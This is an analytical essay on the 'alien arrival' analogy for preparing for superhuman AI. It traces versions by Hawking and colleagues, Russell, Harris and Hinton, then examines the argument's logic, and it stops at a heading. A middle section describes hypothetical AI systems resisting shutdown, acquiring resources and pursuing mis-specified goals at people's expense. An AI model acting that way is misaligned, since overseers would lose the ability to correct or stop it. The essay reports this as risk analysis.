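# The alien arrival analogy for preparing for superhuman AI

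## The alien message and the background to it

The alien arrival argument is a short argument for preparing for superhuman artificial intelligence (AI) before anyone has built it. If a superior alien civilisation announced that it would reach Earth within a few decades, humanity would surely prepare, and would be right to. Superhuman AI might also arrive within a few decades, so humanity should prepare for that too. The argument reached a wide public in the spring of 2014 through two sentences in an article by Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek (2014). They asked whether, if the aliens sent the message "We'll arrive in a few decades", humanity would just answer, "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on". They thought it probably would not, but said that this was more or less how the world was treating AI.

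Of the four, only Russell worked on AI. He is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook. The other three were physicists. Hawking was at Cambridge, and Tegmark and Wilczek were at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Wilczek had won a Nobel Prize for his work on the strong nuclear force. The article was prompted by the film *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp plays a scientist who becomes a superintelligent machine. The Huffington Post published it in April 2014 as *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines*. On 1 May The Independent ran nearly the same text under a headline that led with Hawking's name and included the question "are we taking AI seriously enough?" The wording differs slightly. In the American version, which the blog post *We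 should take Skynet seriously* quoted that April, the aliens send a text message. The science site io9 reprinted the whole alien passage in *Stephen Hawking Says A.I. Could Be Our 'Worst Mistake In History'*.

Hawking and colleagues used the joke to complain that AI might turn out to be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, yet hardly anyone did serious research on the question outside a few non-profit institutes. They named the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had just helped to found. Hawking, Russell and Tegmark also sat on the Cambridge centre's advisory board. The University of Cambridge (2014) and the centre's own *Complacency in the face of AI risk* both mentioned this when publicising the article,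 but the author notes in The Independent listed university posts and prizes and left these ties out. The complaint therefore came from people with a stake in the remedy. It may still have been accurate, and people who think a problem is neglected do tend to join the few organisations working on it.

The article's case for expecting superhuman AI rested mostly on physics. No physical law stops particles from forming arrangements that compute better than a human brain does, so machines more capable than people are possible. The article added an argument about speed, which the mathematician Irving Good had made in 1965. A machine with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve its own design, and an "explosive transition" might follow. As signs of current progress, the article cited self-driving cars, a computer's win at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and the phone assistants of the day. It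 gave no probability and no date beyond "the coming decades". The argument therefore falls short of the analogy, in which the aliens have announced that they are coming and roughly when. A proof that superhuman AI is physically possible doesn't establish whether or when it will arrive.

### Russell's emails

Russell had used the comparison before the article appeared. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he traces it to a talk in November 2013 at the Dulwich Picture Gallery, an art museum in south London, where the audience was mostly retired people with no scientific background. His slides for a later talk, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, present it as a pair of emails. A sender named Superior Alien Civilization, with an address at Sirius, writes to humanity care of the United Nations: "Be warned: we shall arrive in 30-50 years". An automatic reply says that humanity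 is "currently out of the office" and will respond when it returns.

The criticism in the emails is slightly different from the article's. The article's reply, a promise to leave the lights on, implies that somebody read the message and foolishly decided it could wait, whereas the out-of-office reply in the emails is sent without anybody having read the message.

Russell gave the talk on the morning of Saturday 3 January 2015 in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists it last among four overview lectures, after ones on law, on economics and on how and when people might create human-level AI. The audience was very different from the one at the Dulwich gallery. It included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the founders of the AI company DeepMind, Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who would help to found OpenAI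 later that year, and the writer Sam Harris, who later produced his own version of the analogy. The organisers kept the press out of the conference, the institute's first, so that people could talk freely. By the start of February, the institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) had reported a $10 million donation from Musk for research on keeping AI beneficial.

Russell did not intend the 30 to 50 years in the emails as a forecast for superhuman AI. A few slides later he listed "It's right around the corner" among the common misconceptions about AI, and observed that few AI researchers believed superintelligence to be imminent. He argued that breakthroughs are notoriously hard to predict, and that if there is a non-negligible possibility of superintelligence in the medium term, it is important to work on the problem now. He made the same case at Cambridge that May. According to a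 report of the lecture, *Professor Stuart Russell's talk at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risks*, he declined to name a date, and compared ignoring safety because AI is far off to driving at a cliff edge in the hope of running out of petrol first.

Russell's evidence that breakthroughs are hard to predict came from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of getting power from the transformation of atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the neutron-induced nuclear chain reaction, the process behind reactors and atomic bombs. The story shows that an expert's confident "never" can be very poor evidence, but it is a single case picked for its drama, and the history of AI also includes predictions that were too optimistic. Russell recounts one in *Human Compatible*. The scientists who proposed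 the 1956 Dartmouth meeting, where the field of AI began, expected one summer's work to bring a significant advance on some of its central problems, and researchers are still working on them. Breakthroughs can therefore come sooner or later than experts expect. That uncertainty is enough for Russell's conditional, which needs only that nobody can rule out superhuman AI.

Russell's other argument for starting early was that preparation takes time. He argued that a technical solution to the control problem would be easier to find if work started sooner, because commercial and military momentum behind AI would only grow. Professional standards take time to develop, and a global regulatory framework, if one proved necessary, would take even longer. Russell wanted safety to become an ordinary part of AI research, as containing the reaction is in nuclear fusion research, and he did not call for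 AI research to stop.

### What the machines would be like, and why they might be dangerous

The aliens in the argument stand for superhuman AI, which is AI that outperforms people at nearly all the mental work that gives humans power over the world, such as science, engineering, strategy, persuasion and running organisations. Many writers call it superintelligence. A machine that is far better than people at only one thing, as a pocket calculator is at arithmetic, does not qualify. Hawking and colleagues imagined superhuman AI outwitting financial markets, inventing faster than human researchers, manipulating political leaders and developing weapons that people could not understand.

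Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means AI about as capable as people across most mental work, though definitions vary and the differences matter when people quote forecasts. The report of Russell's Cambridge lecture defines AGI as a machine with human-level cognitive abilities. *Artificial Intelligence Revolution 2* (2015), from the blog Wait But Why, defines it as AI *at least* as intellectually capable as a human across the board, so every superintelligence is also an AGI. The analogy concerns a civilisation superior to ours, so a forecast of AGI alone is not a forecast of what the analogy describes. The usual argument that AGI would lead to superintelligence relies on Good's idea of self-improvement. In answers to the public on Reddit, reprinted by Tegmark (2015) in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, Hawking said the critical point comes when an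 AI becomes better than humans at designing AI, because it could then improve itself without human help. How quickly it would improve is disputed.

Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Hawking and Russell both rejected the assumption, common among people new to the subject, that a dangerous AI would have to hate us or at least wake up one day and rebel. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," Hawking wrote on Reddit. He gave the example of a person in charge of a green hydroelectric project who has nothing against ants but still floods an anthill in the project's area.

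Suppose a system is extremely good at achieving whatever goal it has. Its makers have to specify that goal, and they will leave things out because nobody can write down everything people care about. The system will then sacrifice what they left out to achieve its goal, because losing those things doesn't count against it. Russell made the general point that if a goal omits some elements of human values, the optimal policy often sets those elements to extreme values. For example, a delivery robot whose only goal is to minimise the minutes per parcel has no reason to brake for a pedestrian unless a collision would slow it down. The myth of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that, describes the same problem.

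The owner of a clumsy robot can switch it off, however. The argument for a danger on the scale of the aliens also depends on the means a system would use to reach its goal. Whatever its final goal, a system is more likely to succeed if it continues to exist, if nobody changes the goal, and if it controls more computing power, materials and money. Russell's examples of final goals included calculating pi and making paper clips. Even with a goal as dull as these, a sufficiently capable system could have reason to stop people from shutting it down and to take resources they need, though nobody asked it to do either.

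A biologist who put a question to Hawking thought this wrongly assumed that an AI would behave like a rival species. Species compete for resources because billions of years of natural selection have shaped them to, the biologist argued, and an AI has no such history. Hawking mostly agreed. He replied that a designed system can in principle have any goals, and that people should resist ascribing to it the goals of evolved creatures. But he expected an extremely intelligent AI to "probably" develop a drive to survive and acquire resources, because both are useful steps towards almost any goal, a point he credited to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro.

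That answers the biologist for systems that pursue goals over long periods and plan around obstacles. The implications are much less clear for a system that answers a question and then stops. Russell left this open in his slides, where he asked whether a superintelligent question-answerer could exist at all without something like an agent directing its computations. The argument for danger without malice is therefore a good reason to worry about powerful systems that pursue goals this way, but it does not establish that every superhuman AI would be one.

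It does make the analogy fit better than it might first seem to. The aliens in the 2014 article send no threat. They give a time of arrival and nothing about what they want, and a sensible person would worry anyway, because a much more powerful civilisation could do great harm while pursuing some project in which humans did not figure. (Russell's aliens do open with "Be warned", which tilts things a little.)

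### The argument in three sentences

Without the jokes, the argument comes to this:

1. If a superior alien civilisation announced that it would arrive within decades, people would prepare for it, and should.
2. The arrival of superhuman AI is similar in the ways that matter.
3. People are not preparing for superhuman AI.

The analogy is meant to show that people should start preparing for superhuman AI. Tegmark reached the same conclusion without the aliens. In an answer for the website Edge, he wrote that thinking machines will be the most important event in human history, and that to run towards such an event unprepared would be "just plain stupid". The case for preparing therefore does not depend on the analogy, which adds a charge of inconsistency against people who would be alarmed by a message from space but are calm about the machines.

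The sentence about aliens combines a prediction about what people would do with a judgement about what they should do, and either could be wrong while the other is right. The analogy depends mostly on the claim that the two cases are similar, which is open to obvious objections because people build AI, train it on human writing and can watch it improve year by year. The claim that nobody is preparing described 2014, when four writers could name nearly all the institutes they considered serious in a single sentence. By February 2026 more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, had contributed to Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Russell was one of its senior advisers. The arrival date is still uncertain. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at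 its recent pace or accelerate dramatically.

Any of the three sentences could be wrong independently of the others, so each needs to be examined in turn. It helps to know first who else has used the analogy, in what form, and how much an argument of this type can prove.

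## Who has used the analogy and how the versions differ

Sam Harris, a writer and podcaster who trained as a neuroscientist, was at the Puerto Rico conference where Russell showed his two emails. In 2016 he took the analogy to a far larger audience in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, a TED talk with more than five million views. He set out to explain a failure of emotion. He told his listeners that if he convinced them their grandchildren would probably live through a global famine, they wouldn't find it interesting, whereas death by science fiction is fun. He admitted that he couldn't summon the appropriate alarm either.

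Harris's case that superhuman AI is coming rested on three assumptions: intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems, people will go on improving their machines, and human beings are nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence. He added that the rate of progress doesn't matter, because any progress will eventually lead to superhuman AI. His argument therefore doesn't show when superhuman AI will arrive, and it would be just as sound if the arrival were a thousand years away.

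Harris said the most common reassurance he had heard from AI researchers was that superhuman AI is 50 or 100 years off. One researcher had compared worrying about AI safety to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Harris called this reasoning a "total non sequitur" because nobody knows how long it will take to create the conditions for building such a machine safely, so a distant arrival date doesn't by itself show that there is enough time. He then credited Russell with the analogy and gave the aliens' message as "People of Earth, we will arrive on your planet in 50 years. Get ready." He suggested that humanity would feel "a little more urgency" than it does if it were counting down the months until the mothership landed.

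Russell's emails gave a range of 30 to 50 years. Harris kept only the upper figure, which suited his argument that people who thought 50 years was a long time should be alarmed even if superhuman AI took that long to arrive. He also left out humanity's reply. Russell and the 2014 article had both mocked an institution for failing to deal with its messages, whereas Harris was talking about what each person in his audience ought to feel.

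"Non sequitur" is too strong, though. If making AI safe takes ten years and superhuman AI is a hundred years away, then waiting does little harm, and people who start later will know much more about the machines they have to make safe. The time horizon is relevant once somebody has estimated the lead time, which is how long preparation would take to work. Harris's point holds against people who cite the horizon without such an estimate, as nearly everyone who cited it did in 2016.

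A year later Harris made a bolder claim in an interview on National Public Radio's *TED Radio Hour* (transcribed by the language-learning site Tingroom). He repeated the message, again attributing it to Russell, and added, "Now, that is the circumstance we are in, fundamentally." He spoke of a "seeming inevitability" that people will produce superhuman intelligence. But when the host asked how much longer humans would be the dominant species, he said that he had no idea, and that the next 50 years could change everything. The aliens in his story, by contrast, say when they will arrive.

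Believing that superhuman AI is inevitable also limits what preparing for it can mean. In the TED talk, Harris compared AI development to a train that has left the station, with no brake to pull. He recommended that more people think about the problem, and proposed something like the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The project would work out how to avoid an arms race and how to align superhuman AI with human interests, rather than build the AI, which he thought would happen regardless. The arms race has no counterpart in the alien story, because nobody on Earth gains by making the mothership land sooner. Harris thought that a six-month lead in superhuman AI could be decisive, and that companies and governments would therefore do whatever was easiest first.

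### Russell's own wording

Russell published his own account of the analogy in *Human Compatible* in 2019. He had offered his audience at the Dulwich gallery five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity. They included a visit from a superior alien civilisation and the invention of superintelligent AI, which he picked. He writes in the first chapter that the two are alike in many ways, but that AI is much more likely to arrive and people have some say over it. He then asked the audience to imagine receiving notice that the aliens would come in thirty to fifty years. He thinks "pandemonium" would be too mild a word for the reaction, whereas the response to AI has been "underwhelming" at best.

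Russell predicts pandemonium, whereas the 2014 article implied that people would get ready. A panicking world might prepare badly or not at all, so his version better supports the claim that people would take the aliens seriously than the claim that they would respond usefully.

Russell's brief remark that people have some say over AI matters more. It departs from Harris's train without a brake, and much of the rest of the book depends on it. Unlike an alien civilisation, AI can be redesigned before it arrives, and Russell argues for building it on a different principle, with machines that are uncertain about what people want and so have a reason to defer to them.

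### Hinton's aliens

Geoffrey Hinton has used the alien analogy more often than anyone else in this debate, and in at least three ways. Hinton, a computer scientist, won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the brain-inspired software behind today's AI. In May 2023 he left Google and began warning the public about AI. In an interview from the day the news broke, in The Spectator's *'We may be history'* (2023), he said it was as if aliens had landed and people hadn't quite realised "because they speak very good English".

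This remark is hardly a version of the alien arrival argument, because it has no message and no waiting period during which people could put off preparing. Instead, people have failed to recognise what is already in front of them because chatbots are so fluent. This may explain why people stay calm better than Harris's version does, since a chatbot that politely discusses recipes doesn't cause the alarm that a spaceship would. But the remark gives no guidance about when to prepare or for what.

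By the summer of 2025, Hinton had held a public conversation whose title was a question about aliens, but his main image in it was a tiger cub. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) reports that he compared today's AI to a very cute cub whose owner had "better worry a lot about what happens when it grows up". The cub lives in the house from the start and gradually becomes dangerous, which is closer to how Hinton thinks AI is developing than an alien arrival is. The comparison is less useful for shaming people about a deadline, because it gives no date when the danger will arrive.

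The invasion fleet version appeared soon afterwards, in an interview with Hinton on the show *Keen On America* that the podcast hosting site Zencastr had listed by late August 2025. According to the show's summary in *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton warns that We're Creating 'Alien Beings'*, Hinton argues that people should be as concerned as if they had spotted an alien invasion fleet through a telescope. In the better-known wording, which goes further, he said that if people had spotted an invasion fleet that would arrive in about ten years, they would be scared and would be doing something about it. He said the situation with AI is the same, except that "we're constructing these aliens".

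That quotation very probably comes from an interview on Bloomberg TV's *Wall Street Week*. Ma (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' says tech giants can't profit from their astronomical investments*, dates the interview to 31 October 2025. Neither Ma's report, which is about jobs, nor the question-and-answer version in the Korea Economic Daily, *A future where only Musk gets rich could come*, mentions the fleet. But the quotation has circulated together with Hinton's verdicts on which AI companies take the danger seriously, and the Korean version includes the same verdicts. Hinton credited Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind with taking it seriously, and was much harsher about Meta and OpenAI.

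Hinton also said in the interview how he wanted people to respond to the fleet. According to the Korea Economic Daily, he complained that companies and governments picture superhuman AI as a very smart assistant to a human chief executive who can fire it. He wanted them to start from the possibility that it will be smarter and more powerful than they are. The only case he knew of where a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother, so he proposed building something like maternal care into AI. His proposal describes a relationship to aim for, but he gave no method for producing it, and evolution had a very long time to produce it in mothers.

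Giving the aliens maternal instincts would be an odd response to an invasion, since defenders can't design their invaders. The proposal makes sense only because of the words "we're constructing these aliens", which change the audience's role halfway through the analogy from defending against the aliens to building them.

Several of Hinton's later lectures have aliens in the title but are mostly about other things. He gave "Living with Alien Beings" at Queen's University in Canada in January 2026. Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026) summarises it as an argument that digital computation is inherently superior to biological computation, that this makes superintelligent AI inevitable, and that people need to find a way to coexist with it. In the abstract for an MIT talk also called *Living with Alien Beings*, Hinton promises to speculate on why the public isn't more scared. He blames the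 belief that language models are "stochastic parrots", which string likely words together without understanding them, and the belief that AI can't have experiences, emotions or genuine desires. MIT IMES's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2026) describes a similar lecture from May 2026.

These lectures are about what the aliens are, and the word "living" in the title presupposes their arrival. Hinton's explanation of why the public is calm has also changed a little since 2023. He said then that people didn't recognize the aliens because they spoke good English, and he now attributes the calm to mistaken theories about minds. Both explanations could be true, but they differ from the one in the original joke, where humanity knows who is coming and doesn't bother to answer.

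### Aliens that people create or summon

In October 2026 Hinton left out the alien fleet and gave a shorter timescale. Constantin (2026), in *'We're creating alien beings'*, quotes him telling the Guardian that people are now creating alien beings and that "we only have a couple of years to adapt to that". On the day the interview ran, he joined about 400 scientists in signing an open letter. The signatories want a global organisation to set rules for containing models with hacking skills and log any failures. A month later, Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, put him firmly among those who want to slow AI down. He told her that people were putting far too little effort into working out how to share the planet with superintelligent AI.

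Others also compared AI to aliens that autumn. In September Jacob Coxson, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Jagran's *'हम किसी एलियन को बुलावा दे रहे'* (2026), a Hindi report whose headline means roughly "We are inviting an alien", says he compared building it to summoning an alien species that nobody controls. In *The alien invasion of our own making*, a column for the website OnlySky, Krattenmaker (2026) complained that people had created the aliens themselves and were "letting them take over without a fight".

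In the 2014 version, the aliens would come whatever anyone did, so humanity's fault is failing to prepare. In the version where people summon the aliens, they are responsible for the arrival itself, and the obvious remedy is to stop. The original analogy doesn't include that remedy, and anyone who accepts Harris's view that the arrival is inevitable would call it impossible.

### How the claims shift

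The table compares the main versions. "Made by humans" refers to the aliens in the story, since every speaker knows that people build AI.

| Version | Time to arrival | Certainty of arrival | Hostile? | Made by humans? | What the audience should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawking and colleagues, 2014 | A few decades | The aliens announce it | Intentions unknown | No | Do serious research on the risks |
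| Russell, emails and *Human Compatible* | 30 to 50 years | The aliens announce it | Unknown, though the emails open with "Be warned" | No, but people have some say over AI | Make safety a normal part of AI research |
| Harris, 2016 and 2017 | 50 years | The aliens announce it; AI is a "seeming inevitability" | Intentions unknown | No | Feel more urgency, think, and set up a Manhattan Project for safety |
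| Hinton in The Spectator, 2023 | None: they have landed | It has happened | Intentions unknown | No | Notice them |
| Hinton's fleet, 2025 | About 10 years | A telescope has seen them | Yes, an invasion | Yes | Be scared, and work out how to coexist |
| Hinton, quoted by Constantin, 2026 | A couple of years to adapt | Creation is under way | Intentions unknown | Yes | Adapt; his open letter adds containment standards |
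| Coxson in Jagran, 2026 | Danger by the end of the decade | People are bringing it about | Uncontrolled, and possibly lethal | Summoned | Heed the warning |

Someone might doubt that a visit from aliens of unknown intentions calls for a huge effort, but hardly anyone would doubt that an alien invasion does. However, a speaker who changes the visit to an invasion then has to show that AI resembles an invasion, which is much harder than showing that it resembles the arrival of something powerful and unpredictable.

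Hinton's own account of the danger doesn't support his comparison to an invading fleet. Digital Watch reports that he relies on the same point as Russell and Hawking, that power and survival are useful steps towards almost any goal. On that account an AI would seek power as a means to something else, whereas an invader sets out to take over. The harm would be a side effect, as in Hawking's example of the flooded anthill, and the neutral visitors of the 2014 version fit that better than Hinton's fleet does.

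The telescope also makes the arrival more certain than a message would. A message might be a hoax or a misunderstanding, and its senders might change their minds, whereas a fleet that astronomers can see is already on its way. For AI, people have only a forecast, and Hinton acknowledges that his forecasts are loose. In the *Keen On* interview he predicted superintelligence in 5 to 20 years, so "about ten years" is a reasonable middle figure, but a telescope would give a more precise date. His estimate of the danger is even less precise. Digital Watch reports that he put the chance of catastrophe at about 20% within 20 years and called all such numbers gut feelings. A year later, Fortune (2026) gave his figure as a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction within 30 years. According to *Keen On*, he says the number means that nobody has a clue.

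The dates are harder to compare than the table suggests. Russell didn't offer 30 to 50 years as a forecast, and Harris took the figure of 50 years from his opponents. Hinton's "couple of years" in 2026 is the time left to adapt, which isn't necessarily the time until superhuman AI arrives. Only his figure of ten years is plainly a prediction about arrival, so people will remember his version, unlike Harris's, as a failed prediction if no superhuman AI exists by the late 2030s.

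Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had already attacked Hinton on these grounds. Constantin reports Huang's remark that "all of his predictions have been wrong", and Hinton's reply that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. Hinton said you wouldn't get on a bus if you were told it had a 10% chance of crashing. This reply works for his risk estimate of 10% to 20%, but less well for a fleet that arrives in ten years. Hinton has admitted that his 2016 prediction that AI would replace radiologists within five years was too early by about a factor of three. An error of that size would put the fleet 30 years away, which is within the range in Russell's emails. Anyone concerned about lead time would still have a reason to start preparing, but not to act as if there were only ten years.

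The bus is also a different argument from the fleet, because a passenger can refuse to board. Over the twelve years, people using the analogy have moved, unevenly, from asking for research and reflection towards asking for particular measures, though Harris's Manhattan Project was an early exception. The newest requests, to slow development and to set standards for containing the models, depend on people controlling whether and how the "aliens" get made. The analogy can make such measures seem urgent, but it can't help anyone choose between them, because none of them would be available against real aliens.

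### AI as an "alien intelligence"

Some writers call AI alien without making this argument. The best known is the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who suggests in his book *Nexus* (2024) thinking of AI as standing for "alien intelligence". He means that it makes decisions and produces ideas in ways foreign to humans, and that it becomes less artificial as it depends less on human design. One of his examples is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. In 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with a move that experts at first took for a mistake.

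A machine can be alien in Harari's sense without being superior in the sense that the arrival argument needs. AlphaGo was strange enough to baffle the best players in the world, but it threatened no one because it could only play Go. Superior beings also need not be alien in Harari's sense. If a civilisation whose members thought as we do, but far better and faster, announced that it was coming in 30 years, we would have every reason to prepare.

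The phrase "alien intelligence" doesn't include an arrival date, so it doesn't imply that people are wasting the time they have left. Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin still used it to urge world leaders to act, writing in a 2023 New York Times essay that people had already "summoned an alien intelligence". They were describing existing systems, and they worried about what those systems could do to language, culture and politics. Evidence that chatbots reason in unfamiliar ways would support that worry, but it would barely help predict whether superhuman AI is ten years away or fifty.

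## What kind of argument it is and how far an analogy can carry it

People who use the alien arrival argument rarely say what kind of argument it is. They could be predicting what superhuman AI will do to us, accusing their listeners of inconsistency, or trying to make their listeners feel something they already have reason to feel. Each reading needs its own premises, so an objection that defeats one may not affect another.

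In an analogy, people reason from a source case (here, the aliens) to a target case (superhuman AI). A disanalogy is a difference between the two cases that weakens or changes the conclusion.

### Three ways to write it out

As a prediction from similar cases, the argument goes like this:

1. The arrival of a superior alien civilisation would put humanity in great danger.
2. The arrival of superhuman AI would resemble it in several ways.
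3. So the arrival of superhuman AI would probably put humanity in great danger.

The alien arrival argument has the standard form of an analogical argument given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013): two things are alike in some known respects and one has a further feature, so the other probably has it too. Here the further feature has to be danger. It can't be that people will prepare, because those who use the argument are complaining that people haven't prepared for AI as they would for aliens.

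A difference between AI and aliens that removes the danger would defeat the prediction, but a worse problem is that nobody has ever seen aliens arrive, so the first premise is itself a guess. In 1934, by contrast, the pharmacologist Schaumann could reason from morphine because doctors knew what it did. He noticed that meperidine, a chemically similar compound, made the tails of mice curve into an S, which only morphine had been known to do. He guessed that meperidine might also dull pain, and tests on animals and then people proved him right. People who find the premise about aliens obvious may be thinking of human conquests, or of the point that power is useful for almost any goal, which Russell and Hawking apply directly to AI.

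A consistency argument works differently. Someone who accepts a judgement in one case must accept it in another unless they can name a relevant difference:

1. If superior aliens announced that they would arrive within decades, people ought to prepare.
2. If two situations don't differ in any way that bears on whether people ought to prepare, the answer is the same for both.
3. Announced aliens and superhuman AI don't differ in any such way.
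4. So people ought to prepare for superhuman AI.

The argument doesn't require anyone to know what aliens are like, because its first premise is a judgement that the listener already makes about an imagined case. Courts reason in a similar way from real cases. In 1932 the House of Lords found a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The maker could foresee that carelessness might cause harm, and the consumer had no chance to examine the contents. Judges later extended the principle to an engineering firm whose negligent repairs made a lift collapse, because the two cases were alike in the ways that mattered, even though a lift is not much like a bottle of ginger beer. They did not extend it to a workman hurt by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects.

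A critic can refute the consistency argument by naming a relevant difference between the two cases, or avoid its conclusion by rejecting the judgement that we should prepare for the aliens. Someone might think that preparing for a civilisation able to cross interstellar space would be futile, and so feel no obligation to try. That person can consistently do nothing about AI either, unless preparing for AI is more likely to work, which it probably is because people are building it.

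Harris used the message as an illustration, to bring feeling into line with a belief that he had already argued for:

1. The listener has good reason to believe that superhuman AI is coming and could be dangerous.
2. The listener feels less concern than that belief warrants.
3. Picturing aliens on their way produces something closer to the right amount.
4. So it helps to picture the aliens when thinking about AI.

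The order of the TED talk supports this reading. Harris sets out his three assumptions first and introduces the aliens only after complaining, for the second time, that people lack "an appropriate emotional response" to what is coming. An illustration offers no evidence that the belief is true, so it fails if the belief is unjustified. It also fails if the aliens arouse too much concern or the wrong kind, such as a wish to shoot something down.

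### The gap between "would" and "should"

Most versions begin with what people *would* do about the aliens and end with what they *should* do about AI. But people would also hoard food if the message came, and some would probably worship the visitors, and nobody concludes that we should do either because of AI. To get from the prediction to the judgement, the argument needs the extra premise that people would have good reason to prepare, given what they had learned from the message.

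The premise that people should prepare for the aliens is easy to defend. The stakes would be enormous, a few decades is long enough for some preparations to work, and preparing would take few resources compared with what people could lose. These reasons hold whether or not people would actually prepare, so the case for preparing doesn't need the prediction that they would. That prediction matters only to the accusation that people are being inconsistent. People who would ignore the aliens too are consistent when they ignore AI, though they are wrong in both cases.

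"Prepare" can also refer to different amounts of effort. It can mean funding a few research institutes, which was roughly what Hawking and colleagues wanted, or it can mean mobilisation, a large, coordinated public effort with money, institutions and political priority. An analogy is more plausible the weaker its conclusion, according to one of the textbook guidelines collected in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If people should mobilise for aliens who are certain to come, it follows fairly easily that they should do something about an AI that may come, but not that they should do as much.

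### Which similarities count

The natural way to judge an analogy is to count the similarities and subtract the differences. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill came close to recommending this. He thought that if we know a lot about two things, and they share nine out of ten known properties, the chance that they share a further one is about nine in ten.

Counting similarities is not a reliable way to judge an analogy, because there is no fixed set of properties to count and many similarities are irrelevant to the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein illustrated this with a deliberately silly analogy between swans and line segments. "Has the same colour as", among swans, has the same logical properties as "is the same length as", among line segments. In both cases, each thing matches itself, if A matches B then B matches A, and if A matches B and B matches C then A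 matches C. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but that is no reason to conclude that line segments of the same length do too.

In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might be inhabited because, like Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, explained in 1966 how arguments like this can fail. She set out an analogy as two columns, one for each case. She called resemblances between the columns, such as Earth and Mars both having moons, horizontal relations. Vertical relations connect features within a single column, as would any link between Earth's having a moon and its supporting life. A long list of horizontal resemblances gives little support to a conclusion unless a vertical relation connects the shared features to it.

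Hesse required three things of a good analogy in science. The two cases must share observable features, those features must be causally connected to the feature people want to infer, and no essential part of the source case may be known to be missing from the target. Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, thinks these conditions are roughly right but too strict. For example, Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that metal points would attract lightning because lightning shared twelve properties with the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory, though he knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to points. What is essential also depends on the argument. Whether aliens have living bodies would be essential to an argument about catching diseases from them, but hardly matters to one about their being much more powerful than we are.

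Bartha's own account has two conditions. The first, which he calls the prior association, is a clear connection in the source case between the shared features and the conclusion. The second, which he calls the potential for generalisation, is that there is reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target case, with no critical disanalogy. Applying these conditions starts with the reasons why the aliens' message would call for preparation. The plausible ones are that the aliens are far more capable than people, that nobody can count on their aims being compatible with ours, that they are likely to come, that preparation takes a long time, and that it could help. The spaceship and the address at Sirius don't affect any of these reasons. A difference between aliens and AI is critical only if it changes one of them.

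Bartha's method doesn't settle every dispute. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* objects that his criteria still depend on ambiguous notions such as "relevant" and "critical", and people who disagree about AI tend to disagree about what is relevant or critical. One person may think it critical that humans train the machines, while another thinks this makes little difference once the machines are powerful enough. The method at least requires them to say which of the reasons for preparing they think human training affects.

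### Russell's own theory of analogy

Stuart Russell worked on the logic of analogy long before he compared AI to aliens. His 1987 Stanford dissertation was titled *Analogical and Inductive Reasoning*. In *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, Davies and Russell asked what background knowledge would make an analogy logically sound. Their example is two 1982 Mustangs of the same model with the same engine. If one is worth about $3,500, the other probably is too. But if one is red, you can't infer the colour of the other. The cars are equally similar in both cases, so similarity can't be what makes the first inference good.

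Their explanation is that make, model, year, engine and condition *determine* a car's value and don't determine its colour. In the simplest case, where P is the set of shared features and Q is the conclusion, a determination rule has the form

(∀x P(x) ⇒ Q(x)) ∨ (∀x P(x) ⇒ ¬Q(x)).

Under this rule, either everything with the features P has Q, or nothing with those features does. The rule alone doesn't settle which, so we have to check one example. The answer then holds for every other case with the same features. This avoids what Davies and Russell call the non-redundancy problem. If we already knew that everything with P has Q, we could conclude that the new case has Q without looking at the old one.

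The consistency argument fits this pattern well. People may agree on the factors that determine whether humanity ought to prepare for a newcomer: how capable it is, whether its aims are compatible with ours, how likely it is to come and when, how long preparation takes, and whether preparation helps. But they may still be unsure whether those factors together call for preparation. They can take the answer from the alien case, since nearly everyone has a firm opinion about it. If AI matched the aliens on every factor, the same conclusion would follow with certainty.

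Superhuman AI doesn't match the aliens on every factor, because nobody has announced whether or when it will arrive. So by Russell's own standard, the analogy as he tells it is not logically sound. In a fairer version, astronomers would pick up a garbled signal that might mean visitors in 20 years, or in 80, or might mean nothing. Many people would still want to prepare, but fewer would find the choice obvious.

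### Kohler's list

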